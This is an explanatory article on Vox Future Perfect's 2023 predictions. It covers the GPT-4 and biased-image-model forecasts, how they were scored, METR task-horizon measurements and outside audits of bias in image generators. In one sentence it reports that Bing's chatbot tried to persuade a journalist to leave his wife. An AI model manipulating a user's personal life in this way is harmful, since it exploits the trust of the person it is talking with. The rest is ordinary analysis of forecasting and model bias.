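# Vox Future Perfect's predictions for 2023, with their AI forecasts and scorecard

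## The 2023 list, its authors and its rules

In early January 2023 the staff of Future Perfect, a section of the American news site Vox, published *23 things we think will happen in 2023*, a set of forecasts about politics, science, farm animals, film and football. Each forecast came with its author's estimate of its probability. Two were about artificial intelligence. Dylan Matthews gave a 60 percent chance that the company OpenAI would release GPT-4, the next in its series of language models, and Sigal Samuel gave a 90 percent chance that some AI company would knowingly release a biased image or video generator. The list appeared about five weeks after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. A year later Vox judged 14 of the forecasts right, 7 wrong and 2 void, meaning withdrawn from scoring because of faulty wording.

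### Future Perfect and its earlier lists

Future Perfect began on 15 October 2018 under Matthews, then a senior correspondent at Vox, and Elbert Ventura, its senior policy editor. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $380,000 to cover the first 14 months, according to Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018). The section took its outlook from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the uses of money and effort that do the most good. Matthews told Nieman Lab that other newsrooms treated animal welfare as a subject for animal rights people, which partly explains why the 2023 list has as many forecasts about farm animals as about science and technology.

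By August 2022 the team had nine members, according to the EA Forum's *Future Perfect* entry. Four of them wrote the 2023 forecasts: Matthews, Samuel, Kenny Torrella and Bryan Walsh, who also wrote the introduction. Kelsey Piper, who co-wrote the earlier lists, contributed no forecast for 2023.

2023 was probably the fifth year in a row of such forecasts, though Walsh called it the fourth. A 2020 Vox article graded forecasts for 2019, and in Vox's *Our predictions for 2021* the staff announced a third year. Vox was still counting from 2020 when Walsh introduced *26 things we think will happen in 2026* as the seventh in the series.

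From the 2020 list onward, outsiders could forecast alongside the journalists. Metaculus, a website that collects and combines its members' probabilities for future events, turned the 2020 list by Matthews, Piper and Samuel into a series of 17 questions, with Future Perfect's approval. Metaculus noted that its version of the forecast about a US invasion of Iran was stronger than Vox's, and that its version of the one about China's internment camps for Uyghurs was weaker. Where the wording of a new question turned out to be ambiguous, Metaculus planned to defer to Vox's follow-up article, so its members were in those cases forecasting how the journalists would judge their own prediction. Metaculus built a second series on the 2021 list, with 19 items, and a third under the title *Vox Future Perfect Predictions for 2022*. The two organisations later worked together directly on Metaculus' *Forecast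 2025 With Future Perfect*, a contest with $2,500 in prizes.

In *Mantic Monday Mantic Matt Y* on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander called Matthews, Piper and Samuel the first official journalists he knew of to do something like this. He later based part of his own *Predictions For 2022* on Vox's list for that year.

The results before 2023 were middling. Matthews, Samuel and Piper (2021) counted 13 correct predictions out of 22 for 2021 in *22 predictions we made in 2021, and the 13 we got right*. A year later, Walsh reported a slight improvement in Vox's *22 predictions we made in 2022, and the 6 we got wrong*, with 12 definitely right and another two at least partly right, for a "batting average" of .636. Together with the six wrong, these account for only 20 of the 22 predictions. The verdicts printed under the individual forecasts come to 14 right, one "partially right",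 one "probably right" and six wrong, so the introduction left out two correct predictions.

These earlier lists had few AI forecasts, and most treated AI as a tool in some other field. The 2020 list included an AI policy forecast that at least three more cities would ban facial recognition. It came true, and 109 forecasters on Metaculus had put the probability at 87 percent. The 2021 list included a forecast of an AI breakthrough leading to a "game-changing advance in biology". For 2022, Samuel gave an 85 percent chance that AI would find a drug, or a new use for an old one, promising enough for clinical trials, and she marked the forecast right.

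The staff explained why they make predictions in their introduction to the 2021 list. They argued that journalists make predictions whenever they write about what a bill or a judicial appointment will do, and that policymakers would make better decisions if they could rely on such predictions. They cited Philip Tetlock, a University of Pennsylvania psychologist who runs forecasting tournaments and found that good forecasters think in numbers, change their minds often and by small steps, and practise. In the 2022 scorecard, Walsh gave accountability as another reason and recommended the habit to other journalists. Three years later, in Vox's *The 19 predictions that came true in 2025*, he wrote that the point was "less to keep score than to get better at forecasting".

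### What the 23 forecasts covered

| Subject | Forecasts | Authors | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States | 7 | Matthews 4, Samuel 1, Torrella 1, Walsh 1 | Biden and Trump as frontrunners, recession, inflation |
| The world | 4 | Matthews 3, Samuel 1 | Putin still president, no invasion of Taiwan |
| Science and technology | 5 | Samuel 3, Matthews 2 | GPT-4, a biased image or video model, SpaceX's Starship in orbit |
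| Animals | 5 | Torrella 5 | Lab-grown meat on sale, bird flu culls |
| Culture and sport | 2 | Walsh 2 | Best Picture, the Super Bowl |

Matthews wrote nine of the forecasts, Torrella six, Samuel five and Walsh three. Both AI forecasts were about what companies would release. None of the forecasts concerned laws, regulations, court rulings or international agreements about AI, although several concerned government decisions on other subjects: Supreme Court rulings on affirmative action and California's pork law, the approval of a psychedelic treatment, and the admission of refugees.

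### How the authors set and judged their numbers

The list had few general rules. Walsh wrote in the introduction that every forecast would carry a probability between 10 and 95 percent, and that the staff would report back on how they had done. The probabilities ranged from 25 percent, for a Philadelphia Eagles win in the Super Bowl, to 90 percent, which five forecasts received. Each forecast had one author, who signed it and explained the reasoning in a few paragraphs. In the 2022 scorecard, published that December, the authors judged their own forecasts.

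This last step, deciding whether the forecast event happened once the time is up, is called resolution. A resolution criterion is the rule for making that decision, and a good one is written down before the year starts. Some of the 2023 forecasts had clearer criteria than others. Samuel spelled out how she would judge whether a company had "knowingly" released a biased model. For the Biden and Trump forecasts, Matthews said the frontrunner would be whoever stood highest at the end of the year on Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade on whether an event will happen. If a contract there pays one dollar when a candidate wins and sells for 60 cents, traders as a group put the candidate's chances at about 60 percent. Walsh gave a 70 percent chance of a recession without defining one. He had fixed this by the 2026 list, where he named the National Bureau of Economic Research as the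 judge of whether a recession had begun, with two consecutive quarters of shrinking GDP as the fallback.

Loose wording matters more when forecasters grade themselves, and the 2022 verdicts were sometimes lenient and sometimes strict. Samuel had forecast that the Biden administration would set its official estimate of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $100 or more. The official figure did not come out that year, but the Environmental Protection Agency proposed $190, and she marked herself partially right. Her example for the AI drug forecast was a company's announcement of a Covid-19 treatment that it hoped to move into trials. Matthews, though, called himself "wildly overconfident" for forecasting that Democrats would lose both the House and the Senate, when they lost only the House.

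The introduction to the 2023 list also didn't explain how forecasts would be scored as right or wrong. Walsh gave the rule in the 2025 scorecard, where a forecast above 50 percent is correct if the event happens and one below 50 percent is correct if it doesn't. Three of the 2023 forecasts were below 50 percent. Walsh wrote in a headline that the Eagles "will win", but he gave them a 25 percent chance, which under this rule is a forecast that they would not. Torrella put exactly 50 percent on three lab-grown meat companies beginning sales in the US, and the rule doesn't cover that case.

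Matthews's forecast about Vladimir Putin is the clearest example of where the numbers came from. He started from a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A 2021 paper by John Chin, David Carter and Joseph Wright had counted coups in autocracies. In regimes built around one man, like Putin's, attempts to overturn the whole system occurred in 7 percent of years, and about 48 percent of coup attempts in general succeeded. Multiplying the two gives a little over 3 percent, which Matthews rounded up to perhaps 3.5. He thought this was much too low for a leader losing a war under heavy sanctions, so he raised it by an amount he judged by feel and gave Putin an 80 percent chance of staying in power. That leaves a 20 percent chance of departure by any route, nearly six times the base rate for a coup.

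Other forecasts combined arithmetic with judgment. For Starship, SpaceX's new rocket, Matthews multiplied a 90 percent chance of a launch attempt by an 80 percent chance that an attempt would succeed, and rounded 72 down to 70. Torrella used actuarial tables to put the chance of a Supreme Court justice dying during the year at a little over 11 percent, lowered it because justices are richer and better educated than average, and settled on 10 percent for a vacancy of any kind, which implied almost no chance of a retirement. Walsh raised the bookmakers' odds on the Eagles from 16.9 percent to 25, partly because he thought nothing good happens to Buffalo, one of their rivals.

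### What a probability forecast claims, and how to score it

A probability forecast predicts an event and gives a number for how likely the forecaster thinks it is. Walsh explained that of five forecasts at 80 percent, the authors expected four to come true. A single outcome is therefore weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. If an event given a 70 percent chance does not happen, the forecaster may have misjudged the probability, or the estimate may have been right and the less likely outcome occurred.

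Probability forecasts can be tested when there are many of them. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70 percent of their 70 percent forecasts come true. Alexander checked his own calibration in Astral Codex Ten's *2020 Predictions*. He converted low forecasts to their opposites, so that 10 percent for an event became 90 percent against it, and grouped the results by probability. At 70 percent, 15 of his 21 forecasts came true, compared with 14 of 22 (64 percent) at 80 percent and 16 of 19 (84 percent) at 90 percent. He concluded that he had been overconfident at every level except 70 percent.

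Future Perfect's lists are too short to measure calibration well. The 2023 list had five forecasts at 90 percent, five at 70 percent and four at 60 percent, and one unexpected result in a group of five changes that group's success rate by 20 percentage points. A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days and forecasts a 30 percent chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

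The Brier score gets around both difficulties to some extent, because it uses every forecast and rewards numbers that lean the right way. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *N* is the number of forecasts, *p* is the probability as a decimal, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. A forecaster who always says 50 percent gets 0.25 whatever happens.

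Suppose someone makes three forecasts: 90 percent for an event that happens, 70 percent for one that doesn't, and 20 percent for another that doesn't. The squared gaps between forecast and outcome are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, which average 0.18. Under the right-or-wrong convention, the forecaster got two out of three. If the 70 percent forecast had been 95 percent, the tally would still be two out of three, but the second squared gap would rise to about 0.90 and the average to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 50 percent every time.

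Walsh's batting average for 2022 did not account for how confident each forecast was. Matthews gave 95 percent to the Democrats losing both chambers and 55 percent to *Belfast* winning Best Picture. Both forecasts failed, and each counted as one miss. The Brier penalty is about 0.90 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which fits Matthews's feeling that the overconfidence was the worse part of the error.

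The squaring has another purpose, which is to make honesty the best policy. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, the penalty to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The first term on the right is the penalty for announcing a probability other than one's real belief, and it is zero when *p* equals *q*. The second is the penalty due to the event's uncertainty, and no choice of *p* removes it.

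That second term also gives a benchmark for the 2023 list. If all 23 percentages had been exactly right, the expected Brier score would have been 0.186, and about 15.6 of the events would have happened on average.

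## The forecast that OpenAI would release GPT-4

Matthews's forecast came true on 14 March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT stands for "Generative Pre-trained Transformer", OpenAI's name for a series of its models. OpenAI trains them on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they can then write new text.

### The case for 60 percent

Matthews considered release dates and rumours, which supported opposite forecasts. In Vox's 2023 list, he dated the first GPT to summer 2018, GPT-2 to early 2019, GPT-3 to summer 2020 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, to late November 2022. He found GPT-3.5's writing much more convincing than GPT-3's, but OpenAI had not thought the advance big enough to call the model GPT-4. He also thought the schedule seemed to be "slowing down somewhat".

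| Model | Release | Months since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | June 2018 | |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 16 |
| GPT-3.5, with ChatGPT | November 2022 | 29 |

Each gap was about twice as long as the one before, so "somewhat" understated the increase. But three gaps are very little evidence, and the conclusion depends on whether GPT-3.5 counts as a full release. If it does, and the gaps keep doubling, the next model would arrive in the second half of 2027. If only whole-numbered versions count, the gaps so far are 8 and 16 months, so the next would be 32 months and GPT-4 would arrive in February 2023.

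A cruder method is to ignore the trend and assume that releases come at a constant average rate. If *n* successors to the first GPT appeared in *T* years, the chance of at least one more in the following year is

$$P = 1 - e^{-n/T}$$

About four and a half years had passed since the first GPT. The formula gives a 36 percent chance if GPT-2 and GPT-3 count as successors, and 49 percent if GPT-3.5 counts too. Matthews therefore needed the rumours, as well as the dates, to put the chance above even.

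Matthews cited two journalists. Kevin Roose of the New York Times wrote in a December 2022 column, reprinted by the NZ Herald, that GPT-4 was "rumored to be coming out sometime next year". Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch expected it "perhaps as soon as 2023" in *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5* (2022). Roose was passing on a rumour and Wiggers a general expectation, so both reports may come from the same gossip. If so, they count for less than two independent sources. Matthews gave them "some weight" and wrote that he was "not confident at all".

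He didn't mention OpenAI's statement, in its ChatGPT announcement, that the GPT-3.5 series had finished training in early 2022. OpenAI had therefore finished GPT-3.5 less than two years after releasing GPT-3, which makes the slowdown look smaller, and had since had most of a year to work on a successor.

### What insiders and traders knew

GPT-4 had already finished training in August 2022, more than four months before Matthews published his forecast. The LifeArchitect.ai page *GPT-4* quotes OpenAI as saying it spent eight months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. OpenAI's launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog, mentions six months of "iteratively aligning" the model, presumably part of the same work. For people inside the company, the open question in January 2023 was how much longer the testing would take.

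In June 2021, Barnett (2021) posted the question *If GPT-4 is created, when will it be announced?* on Metaculus. The median answer of the 37 forecasters was 21 August 2022, close to the end of GPT-4's training but almost seven months before its announcement. Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous on 1 January 2023.

Manifold, a prediction market site that uses play money, had several markets on GPT-4's release. *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* (2023), written by a Manifold employee just after the launch, describes them. Late in 2022 traders expected a quick release, but the price began to fall around the new year. It spiked in February, when Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine Bing and people suspected that it ran on GPT-4. It jumped again on 9 March, after Andreas Braun, the chief technology officer of Microsoft Germany, told an audience that the release was imminent.

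Some of the trading may have come from people with inside information. The Manifold employee had met people at social events who claimed to be trading on it, and suspected they had placed some of the large bets in February. The accounts were anonymous, so nobody could check. The employee also saw a reason to doubt it, since an insider could have profited more by leaving a standing order just above the current price than by buying all at once and driving the price up. One of the supposed insiders had staked everything on a release by a certain date and lost, allegedly because OpenAI postponed the launch. A delay of a few weeks could ruin that kind of bet, but it didn't affect Matthews's forecast, which covered the whole year.

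The suspicion about Bing, which Manifold's market had put at between 50 and 60 percent, was correct. Microsoft confirmed on the day of GPT-4's release that its chatbot had been running on the model, so members of the public had been using GPT-4 for about five weeks without knowing it. Roose was one of them, and in a February conversation that he published, the chatbot tried to persuade him to leave his wife. His review of GPT-4, *GPT-4 Is Exciting and Scary* (Roose, 2023), described months of rumours in San Francisco about the model, including that it had 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and that it had a perfect score on the SAT, the American college admission test.

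### Whether 60 percent was too low

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March and was cautious about its abilities. The headline of Guzman (2023), *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, quotes the company's own description. Matthews's forecast was right and had a Brier penalty of 0.16, compared with the 0.01 it would have had at 90 percent.

GPT-4's release is only weak evidence that 90 percent was a better forecast than 60 percent. Suppose someone thought beforehand that the two were equally likely to be the correct probability. A release was 1.5 times as likely if 90 percent was correct, so this person should now favour 90 percent by 3 to 2. Taking the mid-March date into account raises the ratio from 1.5 to about 1.9, assuming the chance of release was the same each day until it happened.

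It is better to judge the forecast by what people could have known in January. An OpenAI employee who said 60 percent would have been far too cautious. The number is easier to defend for a journalist without inside information, but it was probably still low. Two reporters who covered the company expected GPT-4 soon, and OpenAI had disclosed that its latest public model was almost a year old. Manifold's traders became less confident in January that GPT-4 would be released within weeks or months, but they could still have been nearly certain that it would be released in 2023.

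### How big an advance GPT-4 was

In its scorecard at the end of 2023, Future Perfect marked the forecast right and added that GPT-4 had been no "dramatic sea change". That description is hard to reconcile with the test results. In OpenAI's technical report, GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, compared with 70.0 percent for GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the score rose from 48.1 to 67.0 percent.

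The most famous result was on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. OpenAI put GPT-4 at around the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 at around the 10th. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4’s bar exam performance*, disputed the GPT-4 figure. The body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI gave no source for the ones it reported. Martínez found that a figure near 90 matches a chart for the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates.

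He then compared GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 with the scores of other groups. For July candidates, he used another Illinois chart. For first-timers and for people who passed, he estimated the average and spread of scores from official data, assumed the scores followed a bell curve, and calculated where GPT-4 would fall on it.

| GPT-4 compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
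|---|---|---|---|
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score of 158 out of 200 but questioned how the original researchers had graded the essays, on which GPT-4 scored 140. According to the news report *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers rejected his conclusion.

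The dispute matters less for the comparison with GPT-3.5, because a stronger comparison group lowers both models' percentiles and GPT-3.5 was already near the bottom. Even on the July figures, GPT-3.5 was below the 10th percentile and GPT-4 was at the 68th, which Martínez himself called "an impressive leap".

His paper also contains better evidence for the scorecard's view. The bar exam was an outlier among the tests OpenAI reported. GPT-4's percentile was 80 points higher than GPT-3.5's on that exam, 40 points higher on the law school admission test, and no higher on two school English exams or the writing section of the GRE, an exam for graduate school. Someone who used ChatGPT mainly to write prose could reasonably have seen little change in 2023, while a programmer or a law student would have seen a lot.

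### What the name of a product leaves out

Whether a forecast that OpenAI will release GPT-4 comes true depends on what OpenAI calls its models. The company had just named one GPT-3.5, and if it had named the next one GPT-3.75, Matthews would have been wrong about the same software. GPT-4 was also answering questions in Bing under another name from 7 February, but until 14 March a strict judge would have had to say that OpenAI hadn't released it.

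Later question writers tried to allow for this. In May 2023 the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a forecasting site then called INFER, opened the question *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model* (2023). A model with a different name would count if it was the successor to GPT-4. The rules were stricter for a Manifold market, *By when will OpenAI broadly release the model expected to be called GPT-5?*, where a model with another name would count only if OpenAI made clear that it was the one everyone had been expecting.

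The forecast also covered only one company in a year when several launched important products. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude on the same day as GPT-4. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to users in the United States and Britain a week later. In July Meta released Llama 2, which outsiders could download and run on their own machines, and in December Google announced Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4. Matthews's result would have been the same without any of these launches. Readers would have learned more about where the industry was going from a forecast of how many companies would match GPT-3.5 by December, or of whether a free downloadable model would.

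Other people that winter were asking what GPT-4 would be able to do. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is just a taste of a "monster" GPT-4 says Gary Marcus* reported that Marcus, a cognitive scientist, expected a "monster" compared with ChatGPT, although he thought that making language models larger was only part of the way to general intelligence. One popular Manifold market was about a probability puzzle called Monty Fall. A contestant picks one of three doors, and the host trips and accidentally opens one of the others, which has no prize behind it. Switching doors then wins half the time. In the better-known Monty Hall version, the host knows where the prize is and deliberately opens an empty door, so switching wins two times in three. A model trained on a lot of text about Monty Hall is likely to get Monty Fall wrong.

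Traders became steadily more confident that GPT-4 would solve it, partly because Bing's chatbot had already done so in its "precise" mode. GPT-4 got it wrong, but a reader who commented on *How well did Manifold predict GPT-4?* found that the model corrected itself every time he asked whether it was sure. Questions about what a model can do are more informative than questions about what it will be called, but whoever writes them has to decide in advance how to run the test.

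### From GPT-5 to the length of a task

Walsh made a similar forecast to Matthews's for 2024. He gave a 75 percent chance that OpenAI would release "ChatGPT-5" by the end of November, confusing the chatbot with the model behind it. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, more than eight months after that deadline.

In April 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/24/23* (2023) recorded that forecasts of an early release dropped. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about seven months after finishing its training. At the same pace, GPT-5 would have had to finish training by the end of April 2024 to meet Walsh's deadline.

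By September 2024, traders in the Manifold GPT-5 market put the chance of a release before December at only 16 percent, and before March 2025 at 62 percent. They were still too optimistic, even with months of news that Walsh had lacked in January. In the meantime OpenAI had released o1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. It was a large advance in mathematics and programming, but it did not count as a GPT-5 release.

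Walsh's Brier score was 0.56 and Matthews's was 0.16. Their average, 0.36, is worse than the 0.25 each would have scored by saying 50 percent. Two forecasts are too few to judge anyone's skill, but they show that the release dates helped little. GPT-4 came 33 months after GPT-3, and GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, so the slowdown Matthews had noticed did not continue.

For 2025 Matthews gave a 30 percent chance that a major lab would formally claim to have built artificial general intelligence. The forecast no longer named a product, but its outcome still depended on what a company chose to announce. No major lab made the claim, and Vox counted the forecast as correct. Matthews admitted that he had listed many Western companies that might make such a claim but no Chinese ones.

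Samuel's forecast for 2026 was about measured ability. In Vox's list for that year she gave a 75 percent chance that at least one AI system would complete a task that takes humans 16 hours, succeeding in at least half of its attempts. She relied on METR, a research group that times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to each model's results, roughly of the form

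$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person needs and *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the chance of success is exactly one half, and METR calls *h* the model's time horizon. This scale also gives another view of the "sea change" question. METR later put the horizon of GPT-3.5 at 36 seconds and that of GPT-4 at about five minutes, an eightfold rise.

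When Samuel wrote, the best result was 4 hours and 49 minutes, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. Getting from there to 16 hours takes 1.73 doublings, or about 12 months. Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, so the trend would reach 16 hours around the end of November 2026, only a month before the deadline. On that arithmetic alone, 75 percent looks rather high. Samuel mentioned that slower growth in computing power could delay progress, but didn't discuss the possibility that progress would speed up.

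It did speed up, and by 21 February 2026 METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 14 hours and 30 minutes. The model's horizon at an 80 percent success rate was only 1 hour and 3 minutes, so its success rate fell gradually as tasks got longer. Putting both figures into the formula gives a success rate of about 49 percent on 16-hour tasks, one point short of what Samuel needed, with ten months to go. In March a METR staff member wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by the end of the year.

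The greater difficulty is measuring such long horizons. Most of the tasks behind the original scale took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. One set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. The METR staff member reported that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With so few failures at the top of the range, the curve does not locate the 50 percent point precisely.

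Samuel's forecast can also be resolved in two ways. Her wording literally requires only that a model complete one 16-hour task in half of its attempts, which a model could do well before its METR horizon reached 16 hours. But her reasoning is entirely about that horizon. Vox plans to grade the forecast at the end of 2026.

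## The forecast of a biased image model, and the missing question on AI policy

Samuel gave a 90 percent chance to the release of a biased model that turns a short written description, called a prompt, into a picture or video clip. At the end of the year, Future Perfect marked the forecast correct, citing OpenAI's admission that its new image generator, DALL-E 3, was biased.

### The criterion and the reasons behind it

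Samuel wrote in Vox's list that she would count a company as having "knowingly" released a biased model if it acknowledged the bias in a model card (a developer's published account of a model's tests, limits and risks) or something similar, or if it trained the model on a dataset "known to be rife with bias". She would rely on experts or journalists who had tried the model to decide whether it was biased.

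This criterion is clearer than most on the list, but it favours secretive companies. A developer that publishes no model card and keeps its training data private will rarely count as knowing about bias, however biased its pictures are. Samuel also didn't define bias or say how much of it would count. An expert could reasonably call a model biased for drawing nine nurses in ten as women, which roughly matches the American workforce but repeats a stereotype, or for drawing half of them as men, which avoids the stereotype but misrepresents the workforce.

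She expected more biased releases because companies had strong incentives to launch such models and no regulation forced them to do better. She quoted researchers at Anthropic who had called the incentives "quite strong". The phrase comes from *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), where it refers to language models about the size of GPT-3 or larger. The researchers plotted when these models were announced and inferred the incentives from a spike about a year after GPT-3, with models from the United States, Britain, China, Israel and South Korea.

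Samuel applied the point to image generators, for which Vox had published better evidence. In Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, said that some colleagues wanted to release DALL-E 2 because they saw that others "were catching up". The company had already published examples of bias in the model's pictures of lawyers and flight attendants. OpenAI first limited access to about 400 people but still released the model, so Samuel was predicting a repeat of what had happened the year before.

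### What OpenAI admitted about DALL-E 3

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, dated 3 October 2023, says that the model's default pictures disproportionately showed people who looked white, female and young, and tended towards a Western point of view. An early trial with users had shown the same pattern, so OpenAI knew about the bias before the launch. The card adds that bias remained a problem "both with and without mitigations".

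One of those mitigations was a change in how OpenAI filtered the training data. OpenAI had found that filtering sexual images out of DALL-E 2's data removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, so the model generated fewer images of women. For DALL-E 3, it narrowed the broad filters and added specific ones for the worst material.

The other main mitigation was to rewrite users' prompts. DALL-E 3 worked inside ChatGPT, where GPT-4 expanded a vague request into a detailed prompt before the image model received it. OpenAI tuned GPT-4's instructions to make it describe a more varied set of people when the user had not specified any. It also tested a second rewriting step by another language model, and scored each combination on how closely the prompts followed its guidelines.

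| Instructions to GPT-4 | No second rewrite | Second rewrite by GPT-4 | Second rewrite by a specially trained GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
| Tuned for diversity | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched with the combination that scored 64.0. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other, but most of the improvement came from the second rewrite, which OpenAI left out because of trade-offs between speed, performance and user experience. This is stronger evidence for "knowingly" than the general admission, because the company had measured a setup that did better by its own standard and chose a simpler one.

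### What outside audits found

Samuel's criterion also required an assessment by experts or journalists, but the scorecard cited none. OpenAI had invited outside testers to look for bias before the launch, but it chose which of their findings to publish.

The most detailed independent audit of 2023 examined older models. *Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) tested DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, the image generator distributed by Stability AI. The researchers asked each system for portraits of people in 146 professions and collected more than 90,000 images. The people in the images were invented, so they had no actual gender or ethnicity, and the researchers did not want to guess from appearances. They therefore made a second set of 2,040 portraits from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, in 68 combinations. Software sorted these into 24 groups of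 similar images, and the researchers checked which group each portrait from the first set most resembled.

They then ranked the professions by the share of women in the American workforce and divided them into fifths. The table compares that share with the percentage of images in groups associated with the word "woman".

| Professions | Women in the workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
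|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

All three systems under-represented women in the mixed professions, and DALL-E 2 did so in the others too. The results for ethnicity were similar. In the fifth of professions with the most Black workers, 22.1 percent of the workforce was Black, but only 4.5 percent of DALL-E 2's images fell into groups associated with Black people. The software that compared the images has its own biases, which the researchers could not remove, but a cruder check gave the same ranking. A captioning program described the portraits, and of the captions that mentioned a gender, 20 percent mentioned women for DALL-E 2, compared with 38 percent for Stable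 Diffusion 1.4.

Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023) used a simpler method. Reporters generated 5,100 Stable Diffusion images, 300 for each of 14 jobs and three words related to crime. They identified the gender of each face by eye and measured skin tone from the face's average colour. Women made up about 3 percent of the generated judges, compared with 34 percent of real American judges. People with darker skin made up 70 percent of the generated fast-food workers, although 70 percent of American fast-food workers are white. Bloomberg acknowledged that skin tone is not the same as race, but that can hardly explain so large a gap.

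Neither audit covered DALL-E 3, but Cordero, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did, using 2,800 images that human reviewers sorted by gender and race. They found that some prompts were disproportionately associated with particular groups. The second half of Samuel's criterion therefore holds, although this evidence came more than a year after Vox graded the forecast.

### An earlier release that may have counted

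Stability AI released Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) in July 2023, more than two months before the DALL-E 3 system card. The technical report *SDXL* (2023) says that large datasets could introduce "social and racial biases" and that the model might make them worse. Stability AI's *SD-XL 1.0-base Model Card* has one sentence on the subject, which says that image generators can reinforce social biases.

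A lenient judge would have marked the forecast right on this evidence, but a strict one could object that Stability AI had admitted only a possibility, in words that would fit any image model. The alternative test, whether the model was trained on a dataset known to be biased, doesn't help much either. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images that includes hate symbols and pornography, but for SDXL the company disclosed only that it had used "an internal dataset". DALL-E 3 is the safer example, because OpenAI named the groups that its model over-represented.

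Outside evidence about SDXL is mixed. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) reported a noticeable bias towards men. *BiasIG* (2026), which compared eight downloadable models including SDXL, found the newer ones fairly balanced by sex but poor at racial diversity. The two studies used different tests, and a model can look balanced on one set of prompts and skewed on another.

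### From too few women to too many

In the 2025 comparison, DALL-E 3 drew more women than men in 28 of 30 professions. Women made up 73 percent of its pilots, though few real pilots are women. DALL-E 2 had overrepresented men. OpenAI's mitigations may have caused part of the change, but the early trial had already produced mostly women before OpenAI tuned the instructions. People outside the company can test only the finished product, so they cannot tell how much of the change the mitigations caused.

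OpenAI had also seen prompt rewriting go too far. In one example in the system card, rewriting a request for a kingdom of tiny potato kings added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the potato citizens.

Google had a far more public failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot responded to requests for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War by showing Black and Asian people in uniform. Google paused the chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where a range was plainly wrong. This release would also have fulfilled a forecast that a company would release a biased model, although the error was the reverse of the one Samuel's readers probably had in mind.

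### What a near-certain question is worth

The forecast needed only one company to release one model that qualified. If *n* models come out in a year and each has an independent chance *r* of meeting the criterion, the chance that at least one does is

$$P = 1 - (1-r)^n$$

If five models are released and each has a 50 percent chance of being biased, the chance that at least one is biased is 97 percent. With ten releases and a 20 percent chance for each, it is 89 percent. Real releases are not independent, since they share training data and methods, but the industry had produced at least four prominent image or video models in 2022 and nobody knew how to eliminate bias. Brundage had told Vox that there was no "foolproof answer" to it. Samuel's 90 percent was, if anything, a little low, and a reader who followed the subject learned almost nothing from it.

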